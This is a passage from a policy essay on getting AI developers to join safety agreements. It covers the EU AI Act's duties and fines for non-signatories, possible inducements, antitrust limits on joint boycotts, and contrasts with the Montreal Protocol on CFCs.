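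Refusing to sign the code did not release Meta from the Act. A signatory can show that it complies by following the code, while a non-signatory must show this another way. The Commission suggested that non-signatories compare their own measures with the code and explain any gaps, and warned that they might receive more requests for information. The inducement to sign is therefore modest, because signing spares a company some paperwork and uncertainty but leaves its main duties the same.

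In the joining game, a company that refuses to sign a voluntary agreement keeps the 3.5 that the practice would have cost it. Under a law that requires the practice of everyone, refusing to sign saves nothing unless the company also breaks the law and gets away with it. The law needs no participation threshold, because the government can start everyone's duties on the same day.

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine their developers until 2 August 2026, so it had held those powers for only four months by December 2026. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. The Commission can demand information, examine a model, order its developer to reduce the model's risks, and restrict the model or take it off the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue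 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine under the EU AI Act would be roughly $5 billion for Meta, which had revenue of about $165 billion in 2024. For a company that gives its models away and earns little, it might be €15 million, less than the price of a large training run. If that company also had no staff or property in Europe, the Commission might struggle to collect anything. The Act therefore puts more pressure on large companies with European customers than on small foreign developers of open-weight models.

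A developer can also avoid the Act by leaving the market. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, withheld rights to the models from people and companies based in the EU. Leaving the market hurts a company that wants European customers, but it does little to protect Europeans from an attacker, who can download a copy elsewhere and ignore the licence.

Market rules also cover only some of what a safety agreement might require. The Act could support duties to assess risks and report accidents, since it already includes them. It does not require developers to slow down, and it may not cover models that a company uses only for its own research. Binding non-signatories to a pace of development would require a new law in each country where they train their models.

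### What members could offer

Inducements avoid some of the problems with threats, but signatories have to decide whether to withhold them from outsiders. If they share a safety tool with everyone, nobody has to join to get it. If they share it only with each other, outsiders' models stay more dangerous. Shanghai AI Lab's use of Inspect, the British testing software, was probably the best outcome for safety, even though open access to the tool gave the lab no reason to sign anything.

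As a general rule, members should publish whatever makes an outsider's models safer, such as methods for monitoring a model's reasoning, and reserve for themselves whatever mainly benefits the company that receives it. The reserved benefits could include an evaluation certificate that regulators and large customers accept, or early warning about attacks that other signatories have seen. When a warning is too urgent to withhold from anyone, members should delay only the technical details that would help a competitor.

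Help with evaluations would be most valuable to small developers, which may have no specialists in biological weapons or cyberattacks, while large companies can hire their own. Members could pay an independent laboratory to test a new signatory's models for its first two years, which would also give members better information about the new signatory. The laboratory would have to protect the developer's secrets, especially if the developer's competitors were paying for the tests.

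Computing access is the most attractive offer and the riskiest. A developer could use the extra chips to test its models more carefully or to train a more capable one. Members could offer time on their own machines, restricted to safety work, and check how the recipient used it. This is safer than exporting chips because members can cut off access if the developer leaves the agreement. But the restriction has a limited effect, because a developer with a fixed amount of testing to do could run it on the members' chips and use the same number of its own for training.

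As under the Montreal Protocol, payments could make up for a restriction that is too weak by itself. A fund for AI companies would need an eligibility test, perhaps based on a company's revenue or the number of chips it controls. Otherwise, a rich company could delay signing until somebody offered to pay it.

The labour market may provide another inducement. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract recruits and customers, and competitors then copy those practices. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. Amodei is chief executive of the company that benefits, and he gives no example that an outsider could check, but the mechanism is plausible. It would have less effect on Chinese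 developers, which mostly recruit in China.

### When competitors exclude a rival together

Developers that jointly withhold cloud services or model access from an outsider could break competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can usually choose its own customers, so Anthropic can refuse to sell to China. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to sell to a company until it signed a safety agreement, lawyers would call it a group boycott.

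A good motive may not protect AI developers from antitrust law. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that had refused to supply shops selling copies of their designs, even though the guild said it was protecting its members from piracy. In 1978 an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defense because it rested on the claim that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers would be making a very similar argument if they said that competition forced them to neglect safety.

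Courts do not automatically condemn every joint exclusion. In 1985 the Supreme Court allowed a fuller examination of a purchasing cooperative's decision to expel a member, and reserved automatic condemnation mainly for groups with market power or control over something competitors need. A safety body that set open standards and admitted anyone who met them would have a reasonable defence. The leading developers would have a much weaker defence if they jointly cut off a start-up, because they control many of the best models and much of the rented computing power.

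This legal risk led to the 2026 dispute over an exemption. Amodei wanted government support for some joint decisions about pace, while Altman and Sacks thought companies could begin without it.

There is a good case for exempting joint limits on speed from antitrust law. Competitors who agree to release products later are restricting output, a classic antitrust concern. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses, so a company's lawyers might block an agreement even if they thought it would probably survive in court. An exemption would also let signatories share enough information to tell whether everyone was complying.

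The case against an antitrust exemption is that companies can already do most of what they propose. They can admit evaluators, publish risk reports and delay their own models without making an agreement with a rival. A broad exemption could let the leading companies decide which safety practices a newcomer must adopt, and choose ones that only they can afford. Open-weight developers would have particular reason to worry, since their rivals could describe open release itself as unsafe. Altman and Sacks are right that most safety work need not wait for an exemption, but this does not settle whether rivals could lawfully agree to limit how fast they develop AI.

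A narrow exemption would therefore make more sense than a broad one. It could cover joint testing standards and limits on the speed of development, under a regulator's supervision and with an expiry date, while leaving boycotts illegal. The US Defense Production Act already provides something similar, giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they make voluntary agreements at the government's request and with its approval. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

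Developers could also ask a government to impose the restriction. American law generally protects companies that lobby together, even if the rule they want would hurt a competitor. A public authority can then hear the outsider's objections and decide whether the evidence justifies excluding it. However, an American exemption would not protect developers from competition authorities in the European Union or China. China opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia in December 2024, a week after the United States tightened its chip controls, so a joint boycott of Chinese developers would probably lead to another investigation.

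### How the problem differs from ozone

CFC producers found substitutes that did the same job without destroying the ozone layer, so a country that lost its supply of CFCs could switch to them, which advanced the Montreal Protocol's goal. A country that loses access to American chips also looks for substitutes, but a Chinese chip can train a dangerous model just as an American one can. Once the country has a substitute, another threat to cut off American chips is also less effective. Members therefore gain more from a brief, conditional chip restriction than from one that lasts long enough for the target to replace the chips.

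The two cases also differ in what crosses borders. Montreal's members could refuse refrigerators containing CFCs at the port, but a model is a file, and anyone can send a copy abroad in minutes. Chips are physical goods, but they are used for AI of all kinds, including medical research and weather forecasting. Restricting them is more like restricting the steel in refrigerators than the CFCs, so it greatly hinders harmless uses and gives other countries a better reason to object.

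Detection is harder for AI than for CFCs in most respects. An inspector can find CFCs in a refrigerator but cannot tell from a finished model how its developer trained it. Members would have to rely on evaluators inside the company, and a developer that has not signed has no duty to admit them. Members could withhold benefits until it let evaluators in, but they could not prove what it was doing in the meantime.

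The *number of producers* is more encouraging. A few large chemical companies dominated CFC production in the 1980s, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Advanced AI chip production is even more concentrated, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips and depends on ASML's machines. A handful of governments could therefore impose a restriction that few outsiders could fully escape in the short term. But China, the most important outsider, is working hardest to build its own supply, and it controls materials that the others need.
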